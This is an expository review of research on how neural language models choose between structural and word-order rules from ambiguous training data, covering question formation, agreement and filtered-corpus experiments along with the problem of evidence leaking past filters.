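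Both arguments support keeping the fully ambiguous condition, but neither is a strong reason to use it alone. Adding one inoculation rate would require only six more runs per model, bringing the total to 17. Warstadt and colleagues' networks pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words switched rules at rates between 0.3% and 1%, so a rate of about 0.5% would probably separate many of the models that now score near −1. The organisers would have to add the exceptions after removing sentences with rare words, because removing those sentences afterwards could leave the tasks with different numbers of exceptions.

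## Forming questions: ambiguous training before and after pretraining

In the BabyLM tasks, a network outputs a label, whereas in the older experiments on question formation, it reads a statement and has to write the matching yes/no question. The training data are again ambiguous, with no inoculating examples. They fit both the structural rule (move the main clause's auxiliary to the front) and the word-order rule (here, move the first auxiliary) from the debate about children. The examples below come from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024).

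| | The rules agree | The rules differ |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." | "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." |
| Structural rule | "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" | "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" |
| Word-order rule | "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" | "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" |

In the left-hand statement, "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary. In the right-hand statement, a relative clause ("who doesn't sing") comes between the subject and its verb, so the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause.

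In training, the network forms questions only from statements on which the two rules agree. In about half the training examples, a marker indicates that it should copy the statement instead. Some of these copied statements have subjects with relative clauses, because otherwise the network could reasonably learn that subjects never have them. Copying such a statement doesn't show how to turn it into a question, so the data still fit both rules.

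Researchers usually score a network by the share of test questions it begins with the main clause's auxiliary. A network that always follows the structural rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the word-order rule scores 0%.

### Recurrent networks trained from scratch

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 recurrent networks, 100 for each pairing of six designs with two small artificial versions of English. One version used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which have the same form with singular and plural subjects. The other used "do", "does" and their negatives, which agree with the subject even when another noun is closer. Agreement is therefore evidence that the language has structure, though it doesn't directly show how to form questions.

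All six designs chose the main clause's auxiliary significantly more often when the language had agreement, but only the GRU with attention strongly preferred it. A GRU is a relative of the LSTM, and attention gives a network access to its internal states for earlier words while it produces its output. Most LSTMs almost always moved the first auxiliary, but one LSTM with attention was nearly perfect.

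Scoring only the first word hides many errors. The GRUs with attention clearly put the main clause's auxiliary at the front in 48% of their questions, but they also removed it from its original place in only 3% of all questions. In 21%, they removed nothing ("could his newt who can giggle could swim"), an error that children also make. In the remaining 24%, they removed the wrong auxiliary ("could his newt who giggle could swim"), an error that never appeared in a 1987 study of children. A high first-word score therefore shows that a network chooses the right auxiliary, but not that it has learned the whole structural rule.

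The networks that moved the first auxiliary usually still represented which auxiliary belonged to the main clause. Simple classifiers could identify that auxiliary from the internal states of the GRUs and LSTMs, with or without attention. As with the features in MSGS, a network could represent the relevant property without using it.

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues compared location-based attention, which selects earlier words without using their content, with content-based attention, which uses it. The table gives the median score of 100 networks for each design.

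| Network | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | (failed the ordinary test) | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The range of 17% to 90% mentioned near the start comes from the simple recurrent network with content-based attention. The range is so wide that the median of 64% predicts the result of any one run poorly.

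A second task suggests that the GRU's 78% doesn't reflect a general preference for structure. The networks had to change past-tense sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present. The structural rule makes the verb agree with the subject ("swims"), and the word-order rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). None of the eight designs in the table that passed the ordinary test had a median above 4%.

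Another design followed the structural rule on both tasks, with medians of 99% and 94%. Its computations follow a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's structure that the researchers supplied. With incorrect trees, the medians fell to 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU given the correct structure as brackets in the text scored only 35% and 0%.

These differences arose even though both the ordinary GRU and the tree-based network could learn either rule. When the training data included questions that only one rule explains, both networks reached 100% accuracy on the first word, whichever rule the data supported.

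### Evidence from another task

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether clear evidence about one task would affect an ambiguous one. They trained a GRU without attention on both tasks together, with disambiguating examples for only one.

| Training | Score when questions were ambiguous | Score when tense was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task alone | 1% | 4% |
| With the other task unambiguous | 9% | 17% |
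| The same, with auxiliaries added to the tense sentences | 1% | 99% |

The researchers suspect that the GRU reached 99% because it learned agreement from statements in the question data, which it was trained to copy. In statements such as "my zebras by the yak do read", the verb agrees with the distant subject. The researchers had withheld such sentences from the tense task, so this would resemble leakage, except that the evidence came from a different task. They suspect that the rule for questions contributed nothing, although the result looks like transfer of structure from questions to tense.

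### Training time and the training objective

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that transformers without pretraining score much higher when trained for longer. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on ordinary test questions levelled off. At that point, the average score on disambiguating questions was below 40%. After 300,000 training steps, it was between 80% and 90%.

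Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth. Networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never succeeded. Earlier studies used networks with either one to three layers or 12, so depth may also have contributed to the low scores in those studies.

But training time and depth don't fully explain the difference, because the studies also used different training objectives. Earlier researchers mostly trained networks to predict only the output, a procedure called sequence-to-sequence training. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network predicts every word of the statement as well as the question. For the example about the walrus and the dogs, that makes 21 predictions instead of 10, counting punctuation and the task marker.

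Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives, each for 300,000 steps. Language modelling averaged about 75% on English questions over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. With the other four objectives, no seed reached 100% at the standard settings. The next-best objective differed from language modelling only in that the model did not have to predict the statement. With 12 layers, it averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds reached 100%.

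They also retrained a GRU, which learned to choose the main clause's auxiliary when trained by language modelling but not by the sequence-to-sequence method. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the low scores of many earlier recurrent networks.

A plausible reason is that predicting the statement requires knowledge of its structure. A network can copy a statement by taking each word from the input, but to predict one it has to work out which auxiliary agrees with the subject. Ahuja and colleagues propose that a structural grammar can be the simpler description of all the text, even if the word-order rule is simpler for questions alone. They found that transformers tended to follow the structural rule when the simplest adequate grammar for the dataset was structural.

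These networks still contain the word-order rule after they stop following it. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention heads (components that combine information from different words) without changing any weights. From a network that scored 30%, they extracted a smaller network that followed the structural rule and scored 100%, and another that followed the word-order rule and scored 0%. The word-order network became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the structural one after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored 5%. Both remained detectable for most of the training.

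They then added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the 100,000 training examples, an inoculation rate of about 9%. The whole network soon scored 100%, and a search over 128 settings found no smaller network within it that followed the word-order rule. So disambiguating examples may change which rule a network uses and also keep it from forming the competing rule. Since 9% is far above the rates in MSGS, the result doesn't show whether 0.1% or 1% would have the same effect.

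### The mix of sentences

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the copied statements strongly affect whether networks learn the structural rule. They trained networks on language modelling, with 50 seeds for each training set, and changed only the statements while keeping the ambiguous questions the same. All 50 networks failed to learn the structural rule when no copied statement had a relative clause between the subject and its verb, but networks strongly favoured the rule when every copied statement had one.

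The researchers originally included these statements to make the test fair. The statements don't show how to form the disputed questions, but they turn out to supply evidence that the networks need. That evidence isn't always enough, since most of the recurrent networks described above also copied such statements and still moved the first auxiliary.

Qin and colleagues then varied the proportions of the two kinds of statement and measured how much each network's score changed between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Some scores swung widely throughout training, although accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. Every network with a stable score ended at either 100% or 0%. When 10% of the statements were the kind that favours word order, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%, depending on the seed.

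The mix of training sentences in the tense task could vary without including any unambiguous ones. "The keys to the cabinets are here" and "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here" both fit either rule, because both nouns are plural. When only 5% of the training sentences had a relative clause, like "that unlock the cabinets", most networks scored below chance on new sentences with a prepositional phrase, like "to the cabinets", and around chance on new sentences with a relative clause. When half the training sentences had a relative clause, most networks followed the structural rule on both kinds. Two fully ambiguous training sets can therefore lead networks to different rules.

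### Pretrained networks

Warstadt and Bowman used a classification version of the question task, in which BERT labels questions as acceptable or unacceptable. The competing word-order rule moves the last auxiliary instead of the first. In training, "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" is acceptable under both rules. In the test, "Has the man seen the cat who is going?" is acceptable only under the structural rule, and "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" only under the word-order rule. All 20 runs classified more than 99% of the test pairs by the structural rule.

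Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, returned to the harder version of the task, in which the network writes the question. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, both pretrained on English, and the multilingual versions mT5 and mBART, and compared them with small networks trained from scratch.

| Network | English questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from scratch | 11% | 33% |
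| Transformer, from scratch | 7% | 5% |
| T5 | 87% | |
| BART | 96% | |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% |
| mBART | 59% | 82% |

The scores for the pretrained networks are averages over ten epochs of fine-tuning. mBART averaged 59% on English questions, but its score varied widely and at times rose above 90%.

The pretrained networks are also much larger and deeper than the others. To separate the effects of size and depth from those of pretraining, Mueller and colleagues trained the same four designs from random weights for up to 500 epochs. Their best scores on English questions were between 40% and 50%, and the networks followed neither rule consistently. This is good evidence that pretraining matters for these designs. It doesn't show that pretraining is necessary in general, because small transformers trained from scratch on language modelling can learn to choose the right auxiliary.

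### Child-directed speech, Wikipedia and web text

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) examined which properties of pretraining are responsible. They first compared public versions of T5, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding layers improved the scores much more than making the layers wider. The number of weights alone was a weaker predictor, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the first word was 0.58.

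They then pretrained their own networks on either 5 million words of transcribed speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The two datasets had about the same number of sentences. They used eight designs and fine-tuned each pretrained network five times. Child-directed speech gave the higher average score for all eight designs. The scores ranged from 49% to 73% after child-directed speech and from 7% to 48% after Wikipedia. The design they chose for further work, a small network with eight layers in each half, scored 73% after child-directed speech and 46% after Wikipedia.

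The researchers also tried larger amounts of text from web pages and from Simple Wikipedia, which has shorter sentences and a smaller vocabulary. The table shows roughly how much of each kind a network needed before it chose the main clause's auxiliary in more than half the test questions. They tested only a few sizes of each collection, each usually ten times the previous one.

| Pretraining text | Words needed |
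|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 5 million |
| Simple Wikipedia | 100 million |
| Web text | 100 million |
| Wikipedia | 1 billion |

On this task, the kind of text mattered as much as a tenfold to hundredfold change in quantity. Five million words of child-directed speech gave a higher score (73%) than 100 million words of web text (67%) or Wikipedia (27%). These amounts can't be compared directly with those for RoBERTa on MSGS because the tasks and competing features were different.

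The exact amounts are less certain than the table suggests, because Mueller and Linzen pretrained each network only once. Their standard deviations, mostly between 4 and 10 percentage points, measure only the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. For the same design, pretraining on 10 million words of Wikipedia gave 46% and pretraining on 100 million gave 27%. Either more Wikipedia text made the network worse, or results vary enough between pretraining runs to hide an improvement. The comparison across eight designs is more convincing, because it uses eight separate pretraining runs on each text.

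The choice of pretraining time also favoured child-directed speech. Mueller and Linzen found that networks pretrained on it did best on the question and passive tasks after 130,000 steps, then used the same number of steps for Wikipedia. This is a mild form of choosing a run by its test score. Networks pretrained on Wikipedia might have done better with a different number of steps, though this would have to explain a large difference in results.

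Adding the 5 million words of child-directed speech to 100 million words of other text did not help. The score went from 27% to 20% with Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% with web text. Child-directed speech apparently doesn't benefit a network when it makes up only about 5% of the text. Mueller and Linzen suggest pretraining on the simpler text first, but they did not test this.

The researchers offer two possible reasons for the advantage of simpler text. A smaller vocabulary repeats each word in more contexts, which may make parts of speech easier to learn, and short sentences often have a more obvious structure. Their experiment can't separate the two. A network pretrained on child-directed speech may also have had more practice with questions, since adults ask children many questions and encyclopedia articles contain few. Simpler text also helped at small sizes on a second task, turning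 active sentences into passive ones. But in the larger comparison, Wikipedia, web text and child-directed speech all gave scores of 98% or more on that task, so the big differences in quantity of text come from the question task alone.

### Evidence already in the pretraining text

For a pretrained network, only the fine-tuning data are known to be ambiguous. The pretraining text might contain questions that support the structural rule, in which case the network could have learned that rule before the experiment began.

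Mueller and colleagues looked for such evidence in 118.3 million English sentences from the web text used to pretrain mT5. They searched for a statement next to the matching question, with at least two different auxiliaries in each. They found 13 such pairs, and all 13 fitted both rules. They then estimated how many disambiguating pairs mT5 would have encountered in pretraining:

1. Matching pairs occurred at a rate of 13 in 118.3 million sentences, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.
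2. About 0.45% of sentences had a relative clause on the subject and at least one auxiliary.
3. If these two properties are independent, the rate of disambiguating pairs is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.
4. mT5 processed roughly 3.8 billion English sentences, so the expected number is about two.

Two pairs among billions of sentences could hardly have taught mT5 the rule. But the search covers only questions that appear beside a matching statement, and a question on its own, such as "Has the man who is going seen the cat?", also shows what English questions look like. By the same figures, mT5 processed about 17 million sentences with a relative clause on the subject and an auxiliary. If one in a thousand of these were a yes/no question, a proportion chosen only for illustration, there would be about 17,000, though only some would separate the two rules. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts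 as evidence.

Mueller and colleagues concede that the pretrained networks have probably encountered the test's sentence structures, and could be producing outputs that resemble familiar sentences. They think this explanation is unlikely because the networks make errors that rarely occur in real text. For example, after fine-tuning on English questions, mT5 usually put the correct auxiliary at the front when turning German statements with a relative clause on the subject into questions, but almost never deleted it from its original place. This suggests that mT5 carries out steps it learned in fine-tuning. It could still have learned from pretraining which auxiliary to move.

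Warstadt and Bowman answered the objection with a task whose rule BERT was unlikely to have learned in pretraining. BERT had to label sentences by whether the verb in the relative clause was in the past tense. In training, that verb always came first, as in "The critic who sang arias praised a lady", so the labels also fitted a rule about whether the first verb was in the past tense. In the test it came second, as in "The critic praised a lady who sang arias". BERT's median accuracy on test pairs was above 99%, although two of the 20 runs scored between 75% and 90%. English text gives no reason to sort sentences this way, so BERT can't have been recalling a rule for the task. Pretraining must have made the structural property easier to use or more likely to be chosen.

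The transformers trained from scratch learned from small artificial grammars, so the researchers knew that the training data contained no disambiguating questions. Many of these networks still learned to choose the main clause's auxiliary, which shows that direct evidence about questions is not always necessary. Indirect evidence was essential in Qin and colleagues' experiment, however, and ordinary pretraining text contains a lot of it. To find out how much a pretrained network depends on either kind of evidence, researchers have to control the pretraining text, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did by removing sentences that support the structural rule.

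## Removing the evidence from pretraining text: how much leaks through

A filtered-corpus experiment measures how much a network depends on the sentences in its pretraining text that decide between a structural rule and a surface rule. It has four steps:

1. Define which sentences the two rules treat differently.
2. Search the text for them, using a word pattern or a parser (a program that labels the grammatical relations in a sentence).
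3. Remove them, and add other text so that the total amount stays the same.
4. Pretrain one network on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, and compare them.

The comparison usually relies on minimal pairs, like those in Zhang and colleagues' test. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, and the network should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. The network is not fine-tuned, so its score depends only on its design and what it learned from the pretraining text.

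Most filters remove direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction itself, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" for yes/no questions. They leave indirect evidence, which comes from related constructions, such as verbs that agree with a distant subject.

### How many sentences a filter misses

No filter catches all of the evidence. Suppose a text of ten million sentences contains 20,000 that decide between the rules, and a filter finds 99% of them. The remaining 200 are only 0.002% of the text, but five exceptions could be enough for the ideal learner described earlier, and ten were enough for RoBERTa-base on one MSGS task. If pretraining goes through the text 20 times, those 200 sentences appear 4,000 times in total.

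The number of deciding sentences the filter misses also grows with the amount of text. Applied to ten times as much text, the same filter would leave 2,000 of them. So if networks trained on filtered text improve as the text gets longer, leakage is one possible reason.

Researchers can estimate leakage by checking a sample of sentences by hand, but the estimate is only as good as the sample is large.

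### A rare construction

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. A search pattern found 2,448 of them in the BabyLM collection of 100 million words, or about one in 4,700 utterances. The researchers removed them all and trained transformers with 97 million weights from scratch, using three random seeds.

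The test had 2,027 sentences containing phrases of this kind, all of which people had rated as clearly acceptable. A network got a sentence right if it scored the phrase above all four altered versions. One version swaps the adjective and the number ("a five beautiful days"), and the other three each leave out the article, the adjective or the number. The scores correct for how common the individual words are.

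Accuracy was about 70% for networks trained on the full text and 47% for those trained on the filtered text. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But the same phrase takes part in all four, so it would come first 20% of the time if the five scores fell in random order. Both accuracies are well above either estimate of chance. Simple models that predict each word from only the previous one or three words scored 0%.

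Whether leakage could explain the 47% depends on how many examples the filter missed. In the last round of hand checking, Misra and Mahowald found 18 genuine examples among 1,000 candidate sentences, and the search pattern had caught 17 of them. If it caught the same share throughout, about 144 examples remained in the filtered text. They take 300 as a conservatively high estimate, but 18 is a small sample. A pattern that missed 300 would catch 89% of examples, and it would still have about a 40% chance of catching at least 17 out of 18.

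To test the effect of 300 stray examples, the researchers also took the full text and changed 300 of its 2,448 phrases to an ungrammatical order, such as "a five beautiful days". The networks' scores on both orders hardly changed, which they take as evidence that 300 missed examples would not matter either. But the full text still contained more than 2,100 grammatical phrases as counterexamples. In the filtered text, missed examples would have no such counterexamples, and related phrases would support them.

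Another of their results is better evidence against the leakage explanation. When they replaced all 2,448 phrases with the order "five beautiful a days", the networks reached only 37% on a matching test of that order. The same networks scored about 43% on the English order, which they had hardly seen. If the networks learned so little from more than 2,000 examples of one construction, a few hundred missed examples of another probably can't account for 47%, so something else in the text must favour the English order.

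To identify it, Misra and Mahowald removed related constructions as well:

- **"The" phrases**, like "the usual forty dollars" (15,781 examples). Removing them made almost no difference.
- **Plural amounts treated as singular**, as in "a few days" or "six months is a long time" (62,744 examples). Removing them made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average.
- **Adjectives after "a" or "an"** (571,874 examples). Adjectives follow these articles about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, and the researchers removed enough of them to make the two equally common. This also had a large effect.

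Removing the same amount of randomly chosen text had a smaller effect, so losing text in general does not explain these results. The last of the three constructions is close to a surface feature, since it concerns only which kind of word usually follows "a". Part of the indirect evidence for a grammatical construction may therefore be simple word-order statistics. The grammatical treatment of amounts appears to contribute too, because removing examples of it barely affected a model that uses only the three preceding words.

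When the 2,448 direct examples were in the text, removing related constructions mattered much less. Direct evidence can apparently make up for missing indirect evidence.

This experiment mainly compares text that contains the evidence with text that has it filtered out. In one further test, the researchers kept about half the examples, choosing either phrases with varied words or phrases that reused the same ones. Both sets gave scores between those for the full and the filtered text, and the varied phrases usually helped more. That agrees with the evidence from inoculation prompting that different examples have an effect that repetition doesn't. But the test covered only one intermediate amount, so it doesn't show how the first 50 or 100 examples affect a network, which is the range that matters for leakage.

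### Four phenomena at the scale of childhood

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* applies the method to constructions from the debate about children. Its test has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena:

- **Yes/no questions**, with the same two competing rules as in the experiments above.
- **Binding**, which determines what words like "herself" refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "himself" would be wrong there.
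- **Islands**, which are phrases that a question word can't move out of. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical for this reason.
- **"Wanna"**, which is acceptable in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The researchers assembled texts of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller texts, about three quarters of the words are transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest come from simple written sources. The researchers made a filtered and an unfiltered version of each of these three, but no filtered version of the 100-million-word text.

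For questions, the filter removes every question whose subject has a relative clause (0.22% of sentences). For binding, it removes sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before a word like "herself" (0.067%). Both rules are broad because the researchers preferred losing harmless sentences to missing relevant ones. They had no direct evidence to remove for islands or "wanna", where the child has to learn that certain sentences are impossible.

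They then checked samples of the filtered text by hand. They found no direct evidence in 1,000 of the 11,000 questions most likely to contain it. By the rule of three, a standard 95% upper bound, there could still be up to about 33 cases in all 11,000. They found six cases of direct evidence in 1,000 of the 5,700 remaining sentences with a word like "herself", which implies about 34 altogether. They call this negligible because the text has 1.5 million sentences.

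Comparing the leak with the whole text makes it look smaller than it is. At a rate of 0.067%, the filter would have removed about 1,000 sentences for binding, and the number that remained is roughly 3% of that. The true proportion of missed evidence is probably higher, since many of the removed sentences were harmless. All six missed sentences, such as "People like her don't often get themselves murdered," have at least two nouns or pronouns before the reflexive word. The filter's rule should have removed them all, so either the program that labelled the parts of speech or the filter itself made mistakes.

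The next table shows the effect of filtering, averaged over the three sizes that have both versions. It also shows the accuracy on unfiltered text at the smallest and largest sizes.

| Phenomenon | Change after filtering, transformers | Change after filtering, LSTMs | Transformers, 10M to 100M words | LSTMs, 10M to 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | +0.6 points | −0.7 | 55.0% to 51.9% | 53.5% to 45.1% |
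| Binding | +0.9 | −1.9 | 53.4% to 73.1% | 51.2% to 75.9% |
| Islands | −3.5 | +1.7 | 67.9% to 81.5% | 77.6% to 82.8% |
| "Wanna" | +10.4 | −7.0 | 64.9% to 92.1% | 74.3% to 82.1% |

Filtering hardly affected questions and binding, the two phenomena it targeted. The largest changes were in "wanna", for which the filter removed no direct evidence, and they went in opposite directions for the two kinds of network. Chance or side effects of the filtering can therefore produce changes of several points, so the small changes for questions and binding are not evidence that the deleted sentences mattered.

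The paper's own statistical analysis finds a clearer drop in LSTM scores from filtering, largest for "wanna" and next largest for binding. But the analysis also includes the 100-million-word text, which exists only unfiltered. The LSTMs' binding score jumped from 59.7% to 75.9% on that text, so some of the apparent effect of filtering may come from the size of the training text.

More text helped with every phenomenon except questions, and the estimated overall benefit was larger for transformers than for LSTMs. Model size and the kind of text also varied, so the benefit can't be attributed to quantity alone. The transformers trained on 10 million words had about 30 million weights and the others about 111 million, and the largest text is mostly written material. On questions, transformers did better after training on Wikipedia than on this mixture (60.4% versus 51.9% at 100 million words),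 the opposite of what Mueller and Linzen found with speech to children.

Leakage probably doesn't explain why binding improved as the training text grew. If the filter misses sentences at the same rate at every size, about 150 remain in the 50-million-word text, compared with about 34 in the smallest. Over that range, the transformers' score rose from 52.8% to 65.1% on filtered text and from 53.4% to 62.1% on unfiltered text, which contains far more direct evidence. Since the extra evidence made no visible difference, the small amount that leaked through probably didn't either.

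### Scores above chance without structure

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* concludes that transformers can learn structural regularities from indirect evidence alone, because their scores after filtering were significantly above chance on all four phenomena. That is a generous reading of the question scores, which were between 53.8% and 55.7%. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored between 56.8% and 60.7% on the same pairs after training on the same filtered texts. That model cannot represent a clause, so scores in this range don't require any grasp of structure. If a network trained on unfiltered text has hardly learned the rule, removing evidence for the rule can't lower its score much.

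The binding scores have a different problem, which is that a network can get many items right by matching "himself" or "herself" to the nearest noun. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the nearest noun is "girl", so this rule gives the right answer. Half the binding items test this kind of locality, and the rule is right on all of those that contrast "himself" with "herself". The other half are meant to test whether a network knows which noun has the right position in the sentence. Two of their four templates have a possessive, as in "John's sister", and the nearest noun is correct in those too. Only the two templates with a relative clause distinguish the nearest-noun rule from the grammatical one. If each template supplies equally many items, a network that follows the nearest noun would score 50% on that half of the test.

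Transformers trained on 50 million filtered words scored 79.9% on the locality items and 50.3% on the others. The average of 65.1% is well above chance, but a network that usually follows the nearest noun would produce much the same pattern. Separate scores for the relative-clause templates could show whether filtering left a structural rule intact or whether there was no such rule to begin with.

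### Evidence in a first language

Yamaguchi and colleagues avoid part of the leakage problem by comparing two networks trained on the same filtered English. The networks differ only in their earlier training text. The researchers first trained each one on 50 million tokens (words or word fragments) of Wikipedia in a first language, going through the text eight times. They then froze its main layers, so that only the values representing individual words could still change, and trained it on 50 million tokens of ambiguous English in the same way. Finally, they tested whether it made English verbs agree with the subject when another noun came in between.

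Sentences supporting the structural rule made up either none or half of the first-language text. Each supporting sentence has both a noun between subject and verb (direct evidence) and an embedded clause (indirect evidence), while the ambiguous sentences have neither. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the two kinds of evidence. It also compares only none with half, and half is far more evidence than leakage would leave.

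The main benchmark, CLAMS, has 50,400 items generated from templates. The second, MultiBLiMP, has 130 relevant items from natural text. Chance accuracy is 50% on both.

| First language | CLAMS, without and with evidence | MultiBLiMP, without and with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% to 61.5% | 61.4% to 69.9% |
| German | 52.8% to 54.5% | 60.5% to 57.9% |
| Russian | 51.1% to 52.1% | 60.5% to 61.0% |
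| Japanese | 51.2% to 51.8% | 58.5% to 60.5% |

On CLAMS, the evidence helped most when the first language was English, and the gain shrank for languages less like English. Only the English and German gains are clearly distinguishable from zero. On MultiBLiMP, the German score fell by 2.5 points, but that is only about three items, and the 95% interval for the effect includes zero. MultiBLiMP has too few items to confirm the German gain or to give good reason to reject it.

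To find out what the networks carried over, Yamaguchi and colleagues changed how much vocabulary the two stages shared. In the most extreme condition, they gave every token in the second stage a new identity, so even "the" was an unfamiliar symbol to a network just trained on English. The gain on CLAMS from English evidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. With 1,000 shared tokens, the gain was 5.8 points. Those 1,000 tokens are common enough to make up about 60% of the running English text.

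This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for structure that a network could apply to any new language. What the network learned seems to work only through words it was already trained on. The frozen layers may have contributed, because the network had to fit thousands of new symbols to layers that could not change.

Both networks in each comparison read the same English text, so any evidence the parser missed there affects both equally, and the gain must come from the first-language text. This missed evidence could still raise both scores, and might be one reason the networks without evidence exceed 50%. Yamaguchi and colleagues report no hand count of missed sentences. As a precaution, their filter rejects any sentence with a noun between subject and verb, even when that noun has the same number as the subject and so gives no evidence against the surface rule.

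But filtering out embedded clauses can make CLAMS scores harder to interpret. Two thirds of the CLAMS items have a relative clause, and a network that has never read one may score near chance because the sentences are unfamiliar. Such a score would be little evidence of which rule the network prefers.

### Counting the examples that go back in

Only Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023), in *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, measured how the strength of the effect varies with the amount of evidence. They trained networks to write captions for photographs, using 348,861 ambiguous captions in which the verb agreed with both the subject and the nearest noun. They then added captions in which the verb agreed with the subject but not the nearest noun, such as "young girls dressed in colonial gear tie their shoes at farm", at rates of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5% and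 1% (about 3,500 captions).

The networks' scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means always choosing the verb that agrees with the subject and 50 is chance. With little or no added evidence, the networks began below chance, which means they more often chose the verb that agrees with the nearest noun. With 0.5% or 1% (3,500 captions) added, they gradually learned to follow the subject. For the training time used, they seem to need somewhere between about 350 and 1,750 captions. At 1%, a typical network scored 53 after 1,000 training steps, 72 after 5,000 and 82 after 10,000, so a researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the added captions had almost no effect.

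The researchers can also use the curve to address the leakage problem. They sorted the captions with a parser and assumed that it made some mistakes. With no added captions, the networks never came to prefer the subject, so the captions the parser missed were not enough to teach them the rule. This reasoning works only because the networks failed to learn the rule. The missed captions may still have helped when more were added, in which case the true amount needed is somewhat higher than the nominal one.

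The experiment also shows how strongly evidence from earlier training can affect the score. When the researchers kept every photograph and caption the same but replaced the untrained text component with GPT-2, which was already trained on a large amount of ordinary English, the score after 1,000 steps was 96.

Kuribayashi and Baldwin mainly wanted to know whether pictures help, since a picture of several girls tying their shoes shows who is doing the tying. Photographs made little difference, but simple drawings of coloured shapes helped early in training. At the 1% rate, the network that gained most scored 91 after 100 steps with the drawings and 33 without them. The other networks that started with an untrained text component gained about 5 to 39 points. By 500 steps the advantage had disappeared. Indirect evidence from outside the text can therefore speed up learning when it is clear enough.

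The four studies handle evidence and parser errors quite differently.

| Study | Amounts of direct evidence | Indirect evidence | Protection against missed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and Mahowald | All or none, plus two halves | Removed in separate experiments | Hand check of 18 examples; 300 examples in the wrong order |
| *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* | Natural amount or none | Left in | Broad filter; hand check of 2,000 sentences |
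| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Half the first-language text or none | Removed along with direct evidence | Broad filter; same English text in both conditions |
| Kuribayashi and Baldwin | 0%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% | Left in | No preference for the structural rule at 0% |

### Bias, indirect evidence or leakage

A network that follows a structural rule after training on filtered text may be biased towards such rules, or it may have learned the rule from related constructions or from sentences the filter missed. A high score is consistent with all three explanations, even if training on unfiltered text gives the same score. The scores could match because direct evidence is irrelevant, or because the network needs so little of it that the leaked sentences are enough.

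For the rare construction, indirect evidence is the best-supported explanation, because removing related phrases lowered the networks' scores more than removing random text did. The agreement experiments show little sign of a structural bias in untrained networks. Kuribayashi and Baldwin's networks favoured the nearest noun until they had been trained on enough counterexamples, and Yamaguchi and colleagues' networks stayed close to chance on CLAMS without evidence. It is doubtful that the networks used a structural rule for questions or binding.

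Putting known numbers of deleted sentences back into the filtered text and retraining at each step would distinguish the three explanations. For "a beautiful five days", the numbers might be 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. If accuracy stayed near 47% until several hundred phrases had been restored, the 144 or so that probably leaked could not have produced that accuracy. If restoring the first 30 or 100 raised accuracy sharply, the 47% might be largely due to leaked phrases, and the researchers would need a stricter filter.

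Once researchers have ruled out leakage, they can use the same procedure to test for a bias. They would first remove the related constructions too, then add phrases in the English order to one copy of the text and an equal number in an unnatural order to another. A network without a relevant bias should learn both orders equally fast. If it learned the English order faster, it would have either a bias or a source of indirect evidence that the researchers had not removed.

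Misra and Mahowald trained six networks on each version of their text, and each network took about 21 hours on one GPU. Training six networks on each of four more versions, with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 phrases restored, would therefore take about 500 GPU-hours.
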